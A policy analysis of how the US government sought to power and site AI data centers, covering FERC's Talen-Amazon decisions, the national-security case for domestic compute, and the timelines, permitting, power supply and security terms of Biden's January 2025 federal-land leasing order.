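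Eight days after Sullivan's speech, Willie Phillips, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), made a similar argument in a dispute over a nuclear plant. FERC is an independent agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. Amazon had a data center next to the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner, wanted to supply the data center directly with up to 480 megawatts instead of 300. To allow this, PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, needed FERC to accept an interconnection agreement with unusual terms.

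FERC rejected the deal on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. Both Republican commissioners voted against it and two of the three Democrats abstained, according to E&E News' *FERC rejects nuclear-powered expansion of Amazon data center*. Utility Dive reported that the majority found PJM hadn't shown special circumstances that made the unusual terms necessary.

Phillips, the third Democrat, did tie the case to AI and national security. In his FERC dissent, he wrote that the decision was a step backward for the grid's reliability and also "creates a national security risk." He argued that keeping the lead in AI would take enormous investment in data centers, and that reliable electricity was their "lifeblood." He cited the memorandum and repeated its description of AI as "era-defining." He also cited the White House's account of the roundtable and a filing by Constellation and Vistra, which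 own nuclear plants and could make similar deals.

Phillips's dissent shows how quickly an official outside the White House adopted its reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning was right, because he took the premise from the White House and from companies that sell power. He named no foreign rival. The extra 180 megawatts was still a significant amount of power, slightly more than the whole capacity of the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 3. FERC rejected the deal again in April 2025, as reported in Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025). Phillips dissented again, calling the industry vital to "economic prosperity and national security" in an opinion published by FERC.

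### The argument, step by step

Sullivan went straight from slow construction to falling behind. Putting his remarks together with what his colleagues said gives a fuller argument:

1. The best AI models need very large data centers.
2. Companies build those data centers wherever they can get power soonest.
3. The country where a data center stands has the most control over who can secure it, inspect it or cut it off.
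4. So if getting power in the United States takes too long, the most advanced AI will end up under other countries' control.

Officials spoke openly about the need for size, as in Chhabra's forecast of 5 GW, and fairly openly about control. In the January 2025 order, as printed in the Federal Register, Biden wrote that building AI at home would help keep adversaries from getting access to "powerful future systems" and would keep the country from depending on other countries' infrastructure to develop and run AI. After leaving office, Turk added inspection as a reason, telling Congress that having the most advanced training in the United States let the government provide "effective and efficient guardrails."

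The administration was less direct about whether companies would leave. The White House assessment noted that slow permits "can create challenges" for companies that want to build in the United States, and that other countries were offering incentives. It did not predict that frontier developers would move, but Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told a conference in November 2024 that data centers would go where people could add power very quickly, and "that's likely not going to be in the United States," according to Behr (2024), in *Nvidia executive says electricity barriers threaten America's AI leadership*. Nvidia had an interest in the question because it wanted few limits on where it could ship chips.

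Officials also left unclear what losing would look like. "Out-built" suggests that China builds more and larger data centers than the United States does. "Offshored," the other word the White House used, suggests that American companies build theirs in other countries, most likely in the Persian Gulf. These are different problems, because if American companies trained their models in Abu Dhabi, the United States would still lead in AI by most measures while losing some control over it.

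The premise about size has held up reasonably well, except that companies can spread a training run over several sites. The White House assessment noted that developers already trained some large models at "geographically dispersed data centers," but it didn't discuss what that meant for the need to find enormous sites.

### Whether companies would have gone abroad

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* concluded that for data center developers, how soon a site can get power "far outweighs" the price of the power or access to land. It put the wait for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, at up to seven years.

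The White House assessment gave rough averages for other delays. Building a new transmission line took about four years, as did completing a full environmental impact statement. A federal wetlands permit took 18 months to two years. Companies can generally seek these approvals at the same time, but they were asking utilities for 300 to 1,000 megawatts within one to three years. In its July 2025 report, Anthropic traced the problem to two decades in which American demand for electricity grew by less than 1 percent a year, which left the industry out of practice at building.

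Still, companies facing a seven-year wait for grid power in Virginia could look to Ohio or Texas before Abu Dhabi, and they mostly did. The five largest sites running in late 2026 were all in the United States, and some companies ran their own gas generators while they waited for the grid. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that the United States could build fast enough and that the president could do much of what was needed without new powers from Congress.

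Other countries couldn't always offer faster power, either. Turk told Congress that gas turbine manufacturers had orders stretching beyond 2029, a problem for anyone who wants a gas plant, whether in Texas or Saudi Arabia. He thought solar, wind and batteries were the fastest option, and quoted Ketchum's estimate that each takes 12 to 18 months to build.

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that data centers worldwide would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of about 114 GW. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported that the agency thought growth was being held back by slow grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins finished chips to the parts around them. Planned projects far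 exceeded what the grids could support in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia. Faster American permits would help with some of these limits, but they would not by themselves supply the missing transformers or memory chips.

The Gulf was the most serious alternative to the United States. The White House assessment described foreign offers of money, power subsidies and exemptions from permits, without naming the countries that made them. It also cited forecasts that the Saudi and Emirati data center markets would grow by 15 to 25 percent a year until 2030. Even at the higher rate, those markets would be less than four times as large after six years, while the world's largest AI site has lately been growing that much in under two. The forecasts gave little reason to expect frontier AI development to move to the Gulf.

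CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, which OpenAI helped fund, described a more deliberate effort by the United Arab Emirates, which was setting up economic zones for AI with incentives for foreign companies and plans for nuclear power. In May 2025, two days after the Department of Commerce said it would rescind the export rule, Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of a 5 GW AI campus. Chhabra had forecast that size, and his colleagues had worried about places like the UAE. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW data center there, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

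This shows that the Gulf option was real, and it also shows a gap in the officials' argument. A power shortage at home could give companies a reason to go to the Emirates, but they need a license from the American government to ship advanced AI chips there. A president could therefore keep frontier training out of the Gulf without building any power plants, though there would be less computing overall if American sites couldn't absorb the demand.

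France and Japan were also hoping to use nuclear power to attract data centers, and both were among the close allies that the export rule left unrestricted. A company could have moved there more easily, but security officials would have been less worried by the move.

### How much control comes with location

Location matters most if a government wants to seize a data center or shut it down. The host country can send in the police or cut the power. The United States might have few good ways to respond, but it would have some leverage because the owner would still need American chips and software.

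The risk of model weights being stolen depends less on where the data center is. Sullivan said in the same speech that rivals used theft and espionage "again and again," and the American companies he wanted to protect were mostly in the United States. A spy who breaks in over a network can copy a model stored in Ohio as well as one stored in Abu Dhabi. Some attacks, such as bribing local staff or tampering with equipment, are easier abroad, but a badly guarded American site could still be less secure than a well-guarded foreign one.

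Inspection is the weakest part of the case. Under Biden's memorandum, the government could test frontier models only if their developers agreed. Turk thought voluntary cooperation wasn't enough and asked Congress to require it. Having a data center in Texas therefore let the government pass laws about it, but didn't give officials a right to inspect it. The government could also set conditions on chips it allowed companies to send abroad, as it did in the export rule.

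### China's power and America's chips

China adds generating capacity far faster than the United States does. Its National Energy Administration reported that capacity grew by 14.6 percent in 2024, to about 3,350 GW. The increase of more than 420 GW was seven times the clean power that Granholm expected the United States to add, and about a third of all American capacity. Most of it was solar and wind, so its average output is much lower than its capacity, but the same is true of much of the new American capacity.

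China also produces about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to a report by Trump's economic advisers described in Fox Business' *Electricity prices may spike due to AI demand*. Dominguez, the head of Constellation who had doubted OpenAI's plans, said in April 2026 that the United States was "very behind" and "might as well call it a day" if the race was about building energy, quoted in Semafor's *Constellation CEO says US not 'going to win' race with China* (2026).

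Power alone does not decide who leads in AI. China has abundant energy, but none of its AI data centers comes close to the world's largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's biggest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Cheap power can make up for the inefficiency, but not for the shortage of chips. American companies controlled more than half of the world's AI chips in 2025, according to CSIS.

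So slow growth of the American grid was unlikely to give China the lead within a few years. It could still have narrowed the gap, because the United States can't make full use of its advantage in chips without enough electricity to run them. China's chip shortage may also ease. If it does, China will already have the electricity, while the United States could need years to catch up.

Trump's officials repeated Sullivan's warning without his emphasis on clean power. At a utility regulators' meeting in July 2025, they described the country as "falling behind on the power side," according to S&P Global (2025). In January 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of needing power for "the race that we are in against China," The Gazette reported. People with opposite views on climate could therefore agree on the warning. They could also accept it without expecting powerful AI soon, if they thought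 AI would matter a great deal to the economy or the military.

### Who would pay for the power

Some groups objected to the whole approach. The day after the September roundtable, members of a coalition critical of large tech companies predicted higher utility bills and stalled progress on climate (Free Press, *Civil-Society Groups Slam White House Roundtable Between Tech and Utility Executives*, 2024). Thirty-five organizations, including consumer, climate, labor and research groups, wrote to Biden, his chief of staff and Brainard on October 4. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024) published the letter.

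They complained that the White House had invited no climate, labor or consumer groups. Ordinary people were likely to pay more for electricity, they wrote, while states gave tech companies tax breaks and utilities kept coal plants open to serve them. They also said that seven of the twelve companies and industry organizations invited faced government lawsuits or investigations over competition: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

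The letter didn't mention national security, and Sullivan wasn't a recipient. In December, after reports that the administration might fast-track power for data centers, more than 70 groups sent Sullivan a letter that did mention it (Public Citizen, 2024). They argued that if the need really was urgent, renewable power was the sensible choice because companies could build it fastest. They wanted tech companies to cover all the costs. They also asked the administration to embrace FERC's decision on the Amazon deal, which Phillips had called a security risk.

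The January 2025 order met some of these demands. Biden wrote that AI infrastructure should not raise energy costs for consumers or businesses, and companies leasing federal land would have to pay all the costs of what they built. He gave the Department of Energy 180 days to report on how AI data centers affected electricity prices, and told it to help state regulators design rates that kept other customers from paying for the data centers. He also asked the White House budget office to recommend ways to involve the public in decisions about sites. But he counted nuclear power and gas with carbon capture as clean, so he did not limit companies to renewables.

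The protection on costs was also narrow. It covered only data centers on federal land, while most were being built on private land, and states set the rates that most households pay. The report on prices was due in mid-July 2025, ten days before Trump revoked the order.

By January 2026, Granholm's concern about a backlash looked justified. Voters were complaining about how much power data centers used, and analysts warned that blackouts were becoming more likely in the mid-Atlantic. According to Newswav's *How the White House and governors want to fix AI-driven power shortages*, the Trump White House and a group of governors asked PJM to hold a special power auction, partly to keep bills from rising further.

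## How federal land was to be leased and built on by the end of 2027

Biden's January 2025 order gave the government and companies a little under three years to get data centers on federal land running at full capacity. Federal agencies would spend 2025 choosing sites and companies and approving permits. The companies would then have 2026 and 2027 to build.

| Date | Step | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
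| February 28, 2025 | Identify at least three possible sites per department | Defense, Energy |
| March 15, 2025 | Identify land for clean power plants and designate at least five geothermal zones | Interior |
| March 31, 2025 | Announce the sites and invite proposals, for no more than 30 days | Defense, Energy |
| June 30, 2025 | Announce winners and set out how they could apply for leases | Defense, Energy |
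| December 31, 2025 | Issue all federal permits needed for construction | Permitting agencies |
| January 1, 2026 | Begin construction | Companies |
| December 31, 2027 | Reach full capacity | Companies |

All of these dates fell after Trump's inauguration on January 20. Axios' *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025) noted that much of the order depended on studies and decisions his administration would have to make. At first, Trump's Department of Energy kept the main goals. When it asked companies in April 2025 for ideas about building on its land, it hoped for construction by the end of that year and operation by the end of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Makes Move to Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025).

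### Choosing the sites and the companies

The Departments of Defense and Energy had 45 days to find their sites. The text in the Federal Register lists ten characteristics to look for, several of which would save time on permits later. On a site away from rivers and wetlands, a company was less likely to need one of the slow federal wetlands permits. In an area with clean enough air, it could avoid the strictest rules on new sources of pollution. The list also included suitable ground, fast telecommunications and room for access roads. To protect the neighbors, the departments were to prefer areas where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average, and places near communities that wanted a data center.

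The departments were to favor sites near power lines with spare capacity and near land that Interior had picked for power plants. But their site choices were due two weeks before March 15, the deadline both for Interior's list of that land and for the Department of Energy to set up the reporting on spare capacity. The departments would have had to rely on what they already knew, or revise their choices afterward.

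Each department also had to determine whether it could legally lease the land it had picked. Biden told the departments to announce the sites that passed, "if any," so he allowed that none might.

Companies would then have at most 30 days to choose a site they might only just have heard of and submit plans for financing, construction, labor, security, the AI training they would do there and the eventual removal of what they built. The law firm Gibson Dunn's alert *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) suggested that interested companies start gathering this information as soon as the government named any sites. The short deadline favored large companies that already had plans for a gigawatt-scale campus. Biden wanted at least one winner to be a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied, and he told the departments to help such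 groups with their proposals.

Winning would only let a company apply for permits and a lease. The lease would come with many duties, and the departments also had to write its terms by June 30. The company would own whatever it built.

### Why federal land

Della Rocca described leasing as the centerpiece of the order. He told ChinaTalk that building on federal land avoids many of the state and local land-use rules that usually slow data center construction. The president can tell his secretaries of defense and energy what to do with land their departments run, but he can't simply overrule a county that refuses to rezone a field for a data center.

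State and local authorities normally decide where data centers go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), and they would keep much of their power on a federal site. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a large new source of pollution, such as a gas plant, and states issue most of these permits. In November 2025, Virginia listed 184 of these permits for its more than 660 data centers, mostly for diesel backup generators. Biden couldn't order the states to hurry. He told the Environmental Protection Agency to contact the state and local officials responsible for each chosen site within 30 days and help them understand what they would review.

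States also decide where most power plants and transmission lines can be built. A company on federal land might avoid county zoning but still have to wait for the state to approve the line connecting its site to the grid. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted that the order offered no way to speed up the many non-federal permits such a line would probably need.

Federal ownership adds legal work. *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025), a set of slides for developers by the law firm Perkins Coie, refers to a "dizzying list of statutes" under which agencies can sell or lease land. The Army, for example, can grant leases of up to 50 years on land it wants to keep. The Department of Energy relies partly on its powers over property the government originally acquired for atomic energy. Both have to consider whether they will need the land, what condition it is in, and how a project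 would affect nearby communities and tribes.

Lawyers at the same firm later doubted that the trade was worth it, because federal land might be too difficult and slow for an industry growing this fast (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*). Bazilian and Owens (2026) were a little more positive in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*. They argued that controlling a site removes one bottleneck, but that a developer still has to get through leasing, environmental review, financing and construction, and find power. Since speed matters most to developers, federal sites were mainly worth having if the government could deliver permits and electricity faster there.

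### Shortening the environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a land lease before granting it. The agency can still approve a harmful project, but opponents can sue if it skips a step. A company building on private land can avoid NEPA if its project needs no major federal decision. Tim Fist of IFP, in the same interview as Della Rocca, saw this as one of two big gaps in the order, along with its clean power requirement.

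The most thorough kind of review is an environmental impact statement. The day before Biden signed the order, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality published its latest figures on how long these take, in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). It reports that the median statement finished in 2024 had taken 2.2 years, and that 41 percent had taken two years or less. Two years is now the legal limit, though agencies can extend it. The 2.2-year median is compatible with the four-year average in the White House's assessment of AI infrastructure, because a few very slow reviews pull up the average. The average for 2021 to 2024 was 3.8 years, including the wait for the agency's final decision.

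The order gave agencies about eight months to review individual sites, from around the end of April 2025 to December 31, the target date for permits. Of the 1,903 environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, only 118, or about 6 percent, took a year or less. A typical one started in late April 2025 would have ended in mid-2027, leaving six months to build the data center by the end of 2027.

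Biden's main way of saving time was a programmatic review, in which an agency studies the effects that many similar projects share once, rather than for each project. For data centers, these might include water use for cooling and fumes from backup generators. When a company later proposes a site, the agency relies on the general study and examines only what is different there, such as a rare species or a local water shortage. The Bureau of Land Management, the part of Interior that runs much of the federal land in the West, had already done a programmatic review for solar farms. Biden told Interior to favor land that the bureau had set aside for solar through that review.

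The Department of Defense had to lead the programmatic review for data centers and finish it when the call for proposals closed, or as soon as possible afterward. The call was to close by the end of April, so to finish on time the department had three and a half months to write a study that agencies would rely on for every site.

If the study was good enough, an agency might need only an environmental assessment for each site, a shorter document on whether the effects are serious enough to require a full impact statement. At the Department of Transportation, assessments took 9.6 months on average. An assessment of that length begun at the end of April would have finished in mid-February 2026, seven weeks after the permit deadline. The deadline was therefore tight but achievable for a site with few environmental problems, and close to impossible for one that needed a full impact statement.

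The order also called for more use of categorical exclusions, which the fact sheet released with Biden's statement described as the fastest form of review. An exclusion covers a type of project that an agency has already found does not significantly harm the environment, so a new project of that type needs neither an environmental assessment nor an impact statement. Agencies had 60 days to look for possible new exclusions for AI infrastructure and 120 days to propose them for public comment. They could also adopt exclusions that other agencies already used.

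Arnab Datta, Fist's colleague, told ChinaTalk that Congress created a similar exclusion for some oil and gas drilling in 2005, and that it was one of the policies behind the shale boom. But an agency could hardly claim that a gigawatt-scale data center and its power plants had no significant effects. Exclusions were more likely to help with smaller parts of a project, such as fiber-optic cables or the first wells at a geothermal plant, which makes electricity from underground heat.

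### Finding power for the sites

Della Rocca thought data centers could get power sooner by using grid connections that already existed or had approval. Many power plants need their full connection only part of the time. A gas plant that runs mostly on hot afternoons, for example, could share its connection with a solar farm that another company builds beside it. The order also encouraged "clean repowering," in which a new clean plant replaces some of the output of an old coal or gas plant at the same connection.

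Some planned plants had cleared the interconnection queue and signed an agreement with the grid operator, but had no buyer for their power and hadn't started construction. Without a buyer for the power, it is hard to borrow money to build a plant. A data center company could get such a project moving by signing a long-term contract, and skip years of waiting for approval. Biden told the Department of Energy to make grid operators report these projects and any unused connections, and to put the owners in touch with the winning companies. The department also had until mid-May to list the most promising underused connection points.

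This was probably the most useful part of the scheme for anyone trying to open a site by 2027, because it didn't depend on fixing the queue. But a planned plant may have no buyer for a good reason, such as a bad location or expensive grid upgrades. The order at least required grid operators to report what those upgrades would cost.

The data center also needed a connection to the grid. The Congressional Research Service found no standard federal process for connecting large customers, so the local utility or grid operator usually decides which studies and upgrades a connection requires. Biden could only tell the Department of Energy to work with utilities and grid operators on what was needed to connect the federal sites by the end of 2027. FERC might have done more, but it is an independent agency, so the order's instructions did not bind it.

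For new power plants, Interior had to look for land near high-voltage lines that had at least a gigawatt of spare capacity or could get it through upgrades. The geothermal zones were meant to focus Interior's permit staff on the most promising areas. Della Rocca was most excited about geothermal, but he expected only the conventional kind, which uses natural reservoirs of hot water, to contribute much by 2028. The newer kind, in which companies fracture hot rock and pump water through it, would mostly come later. Datta said it takes three wells to produce about 10 megawatts this way, so a gigawatt would require about 300. Solar farms and batteries, which are the quickest to build, would have had to supply much of the new clean power in 2027.

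### New power lines

Even with power plants nearby, many sites would need new transmission lines. Della Rocca wanted the Department of Energy to use little-known powers to build them with private companies. Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, for example, lets the department design, build and own lines, alone or with others, through two federal agencies that sell hydropower, according to the department's *Section 1222 Program*. Della Rocca said the department's analysis under Obama suggested that such powers could replace long state approval processes in some circumstances.

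The department had used Section 1222 for a partnership before. In March 2016 it agreed to take part in Plains & Eastern, a long line meant to carry wind power east from Oklahoma. National Law Review reported that the department's authority survived its first legal challenge. But the department and the developer ended the agreement in March 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Plains & Eastern Clean Line Transmission Line*, and nobody had built the line. The department therefore had no finished project to copy, but this failure doesn't show that Della Rocca's idea was unworkable, because a link of a few dozen miles to a data center would be much easier.

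Biden gave the department until September 30, 2025, to work out which powers it had and start using them. That left 27 months to plan, approve and build the lines. Even the White House's estimate was four years. Other estimates are higher, though they measure different things. Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) gives an average of six and a half years just to get a permit, and IFP's *Special Compute Zones* puts some lines at more than twenty years, twice the average for a whole project.

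Builders had also lost practice at putting up high-voltage lines. The United States completed 888 miles of them in 2024, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2013, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025). The schedule could therefore work only for sites already near high-capacity lines, which is presumably why Biden made access to them a criterion for choosing sites.

The federal government has one stronger but slower power. If the Department of Energy designates an area as a national transmission corridor, FERC can approve a line there that a state has rejected or failed to approve. Biden told the department to consider new corridors around the federal sites after a study it does every three years. Della Rocca acknowledged that setting up a corridor takes a long time, and as of December 2025 the department had not finalized any.

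### Two years to build

A fast developer that started construction on January 1, 2026, could have had the data center buildings ready by the order's deadline at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began, although the shortest time was xAI's projection for its own site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates two to three years for a very large data center or a power plant.

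Getting the electrical equipment was harder. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, then lower it so customers can use it. Della Rocca put the wait for one at two and a half to three years. The wait had grown from about 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

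Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites the consultancy's figures for the second quarter of 2025, when companies chosen under the executive order would have been ordering transformers. The average wait was 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. A company chosen on June 30, 2025, that ordered both that day would have received the first in mid-December 2027 and the second in April 2028. On those averages, a site that needed a new power plant would have missed the end-of-2027 deadline even with no other delays.

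Some buyers could get transformers sooner than average. A large company might redirect transformers it had ordered for another project, and the owner of a planned power plant might already have bought some. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there was no real shortage and that he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He blamed utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. He earns a commission on each sale, and the magazine found his claim hard to verify.

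To help transformer makers, the departments had to ask them within 90 days what they needed, and the Department of Energy would publish yearly forecasts of demand. It could also buy transformers and resell them later, so that manufacturers could expand without worrying that demand would disappear. These were sensible responses to a shortage of factories, but a new factory takes years. Siemens Energy's plant in North Carolina was due to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's in Virginia was expected by 2028.

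IFP wanted a more forceful approach using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies fill national defense orders first. Datta said Biden's successor could use it to give data centers priority for transformers and gas turbines. That could have saved a federal site a year or more. It would also have made other customers wait longer, including utilities replacing old equipment, and Biden had promised that these sites wouldn't raise other people's electricity costs.

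### Lawsuits

Opponents of a project can sue, claiming that an agency did not properly follow NEPA or another permit law, and a judge can stop construction during the case. Datta's *Compute in America* treated this risk as the main obstacle to building power for AI in the United States, and cited the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, whose approval took a decade. A federal site had two years for construction, with equipment arriving in the last few weeks, so even a six-month injunction would have made it miss the end-of-2027 deadline.

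Della Rocca and IFP drew different lessons from this. IFP argued that the order left companies too uncertain about permits, and that the president should use the Defense Production Act to simplify the procedures on federal land. Datta stressed that simplifying them need not mean skipping environmental reviews. Della Rocca worried that unusual legal shortcuts would invite lawsuits. He thought it was worth following the law very closely, because a company stuck in court before construction loses more time than the shortcuts saved.

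His caution makes sense for a first set of sites, when no court has yet ruled on the approach. But it conflicted with his timetable. A programmatic review written in three and a half months, followed by site reviews in eight months, would have given opponents many possible flaws to look for.

### How firm the deadlines were

Biden told the two departments to find three sites each "if possible," and Interior to designate five geothermal zones on the same condition. The departments had to announce "any winning proposals," which allowed for none, so officials could have followed every instruction without leasing any land. Agencies were to issue permits by the end of 2025 or as soon as they legally could. The December 2027 date was a target for the departments to write into leases, subject to other legal requirements, and the order set no penalty for missing it.

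Some of these qualifications are routine. A president can't set aside an act of Congress by executive order, so lawyers usually add phrases such as "consistent with applicable law." The standard final section also made the whole order depend on available funds, and barred anyone from using it to sue the government over a missed deadline. But "if possible" suggests that the drafters weren't sure the departments had six suitable sites.

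The schedule would depend heavily on how hard officials pushed. After he left, Della Rocca called effective implementation a "linchpin" and supported the case for strong leadership from the White House. IFP had proposed appointing one person to run the whole effort, but Biden divided the work among several departments, six days before most of their leaders were due to leave.

### Plans for the 2030s

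The order also covered the years after 2027. It gave the Departments of Defense and Energy 180 days to list ten sites, or as many as they could find, where new nuclear plants could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035. Some of these could be the same sites chosen for the data centers. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that nuclear power was a good option for the 2030s but very unlikely to help in the late 2020s.

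Within a year, the departments also had to publish plans for getting these nuclear plants built, covering how to choose and license reactors, transport uranium and store spent fuel. A nuclear plant can run for decades, so the plans made sense only if data centers or other users nearby would still need a lot of power long after the first federal sites opened.

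## What developers had to give in return

Section 4(h) of the January 2025 order, as published in the Federal Register, lists ten terms for the leases. One was the schedule, which set a target of full operation by the end of 2027. The other nine covered what a company had to do in exchange for the land.

The Departments of Defense and Energy had some freedom in applying these terms. Biden told them to require the terms as far as their legal powers allowed and as far as doing so was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who thought a term did more harm than good could probably have softened it without a new order.

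### Security, testing and investors

Four of the terms make the most sense if officials expected AI models to become dangerous or to determine which country was stronger.

First, companies would have to guard against theft and sabotage by following government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These would protect the data center and everything in it, including model weights. The Department of Commerce would choose the standards through its standards agency and the AI Safety Institute, a new body within that agency that tested advanced models. The institute also had to write security guidelines for training and running frontier models. The Department of Defense had a year to issue stricter rules for protecting chips and other computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Department of Energy was to impose essentially the same rules on its own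 land.

Companies would also have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, agreeing to joint research and to tests of any model that anyone developed, ran or stored at the site. The tests would cover risks to national security and other serious risks. Through the lease, the government could get the consent it needed for such tests in advance. But the requirement didn't let the government block the release of a model that did badly, and such memorandums are often not legally binding. The requirement could also have been awkward for cloud companies. Oracle, for example, owns data centers that OpenAI uses, so on a federal site it would have had to help arrange tests of its customer's models.

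The third term required companies to report who was investing in the site and in the AI models there, where this mattered for national security. The two secretaries could tell a company to limit the role of any investor they considered a risk. The wording covered "any person," American or not, but the concern was probably foreign money. As IFP noted, Microsoft had recently announced a $100 billion partnership with the investment firm BlackRock and MGX, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, to pay for data centers and power. A developer with a partner like MGX might have had to keep that partner out of a federal site.

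Companies also had to help the government use AI for defense and intelligence. They would take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security, and sell agencies access to the models on terms at least as good as market rates. As far as possible, they had to sell this access in a way that let agencies switch suppliers later. The government would not get a share in the models.

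All four terms also have more ordinary uses, since model weights are valuable trade secrets and any military department would want to know who was building on its land.

### Why security was tied to federal help

Fist argued for this arrangement in his ChinaTalk interview. American companies believed they were building models that could change the global balance of military and economic power within a few years. If they were right, it was very important to keep the models from being stolen. Much of that protection has to be built into the data center, and stopping a foreign intelligence service is difficult and expensive. A company that spends enough on it risks falling behind competitors that don't.

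IFP called it a market failure that each AI company has a reason to spend less on security than the public would want. If China copied an American model, the developer would lose some business, but the whole country would bear the risk of an adversary using the model against it. IFP proposed giving faster access to power and permits, which the companies badly wanted, only to those with strong security. Spending on security would then help a company compete.

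Earlier federal programs had also attached conditions to their money. Companies that took federal money for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China and Russia, and the government could take the money back if they broke that promise. Utilities that received smart grid grants in 2009 had to have cybersecurity plans.

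But those programs gave companies money. Under the January 2025 order, a company would pay market rent for the land and cover the cost of the government's environmental reviews. The only benefit would be speed, and it was doubtful that building on federal land would be any faster. A company that found the conditions too burdensome could train the same model on private land in Texas without them. The security terms could therefore protect only the models of companies that found the rest of the deal attractive enough to accept.

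IFP also thought the terms were too weak to stop the most capable attackers. It wanted the intelligence agencies to test data centers by trying to break into them, to screen employees with access to sensitive hardware, and to help track shipments of equipment. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, was skeptical about the screening. He said American AI companies would need Chinese citizens on staff to win, and that counterintelligence checks on every researcher would ruin the industry.

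Fist admitted that spies would probably steal the models eventually. He still thought a delay was worth having, because he expected developers to use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, partly to speed up their own research. A delay is more useful when AI is improving quickly, because a rival who steals a model a year late is then still well behind.

### Costs, competition and labor

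Companies had to pay a very broad range of costs, including the clean power, any transmission lines the data center needed, and removing the buildings at the end. They also had to cover what grid operators and others outside the contract spent because of the project. Utilities often recover the cost of new lines from all their customers, so the requirement mattered to nearby households. It probably mattered less to the developers, who were already planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a single site.

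To serve industrial and competition policy, companies had to plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms, on equal terms and without making it hard for them to switch providers. The requirement covered only compute that the company wasn't using for frontier training and hadn't allocated under another part of the lease, so a busy developer might have had little to offer.

AI developers also had to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips from factories in the United States, as far as practicable. The departments would decide how large that share should be. Taiwan made nearly all of the world's leading AI chips at the time, so the order let developers instead submit a plan for testing and approving American-made chips for their data centers as soon as practicable. The requirement also had a security purpose, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

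Labor standards were one of sixteen criteria for choosing among applicants, not a term of the leases. Applicants could improve their chances by paying the prevailing local wage, hiring apprentices and signing an agreement with unions before construction. They also had to have a plan for the risks that AI posed to workers. The departments had to consult the attorney general about how their choices would affect competition in the AI market, and consider whether an applicant already had another federal site.

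### Matching power use hour by hour

The clean power term was the hardest to meet by the end of 2027. While a data center was operating, its owners needed enough new clean power to cover its planned use. That power had to match the data center's consumption in every hour. The power also had to be deliverable to the data center, so a solar farm in Nevada couldn't count toward a data center in Ohio.

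Companies that claim to run on clean power have usually bought as much clean electricity over a year as they used. But a company that buys only solar power still depends at night on whatever is running on the grid, often gas. Biden's order required more than annual matching, with the stated aims of keeping new data centers from taking clean power away from other customers, leaving the grid short or increasing its emissions.

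Suppose, for example, that a site in the Nevada desert uses a steady 1 gigawatt (GW). On a winter day it gets nine hours of useful sun, and each GW of solar panels produces 5.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Its batteries return 90 percent of the electricity that goes into them.

| Over one day | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Total use (1 GW for 24 hours) | 24 GWh |
| Direct from the panels during nine hours of sun | 9 GWh |
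| From the batteries during the other 15 hours | 15 GWh |
| Needed to charge the batteries (15 ÷ 0.9) | 16.7 GWh |
| Total the panels must produce (9 + 16.7) | 25.7 GWh |

If each gigawatt of panels produces 5.2 GWh a day, the site needs about 5 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), from the energy think tank Ember, gives the same sizes for an average day in Las Vegas. If every day were like this one and the company only had to match its total use over the year, it would need only 4.6 GW of panels and no batteries. The extra equipment for hourly matching is therefore mostly batteries.

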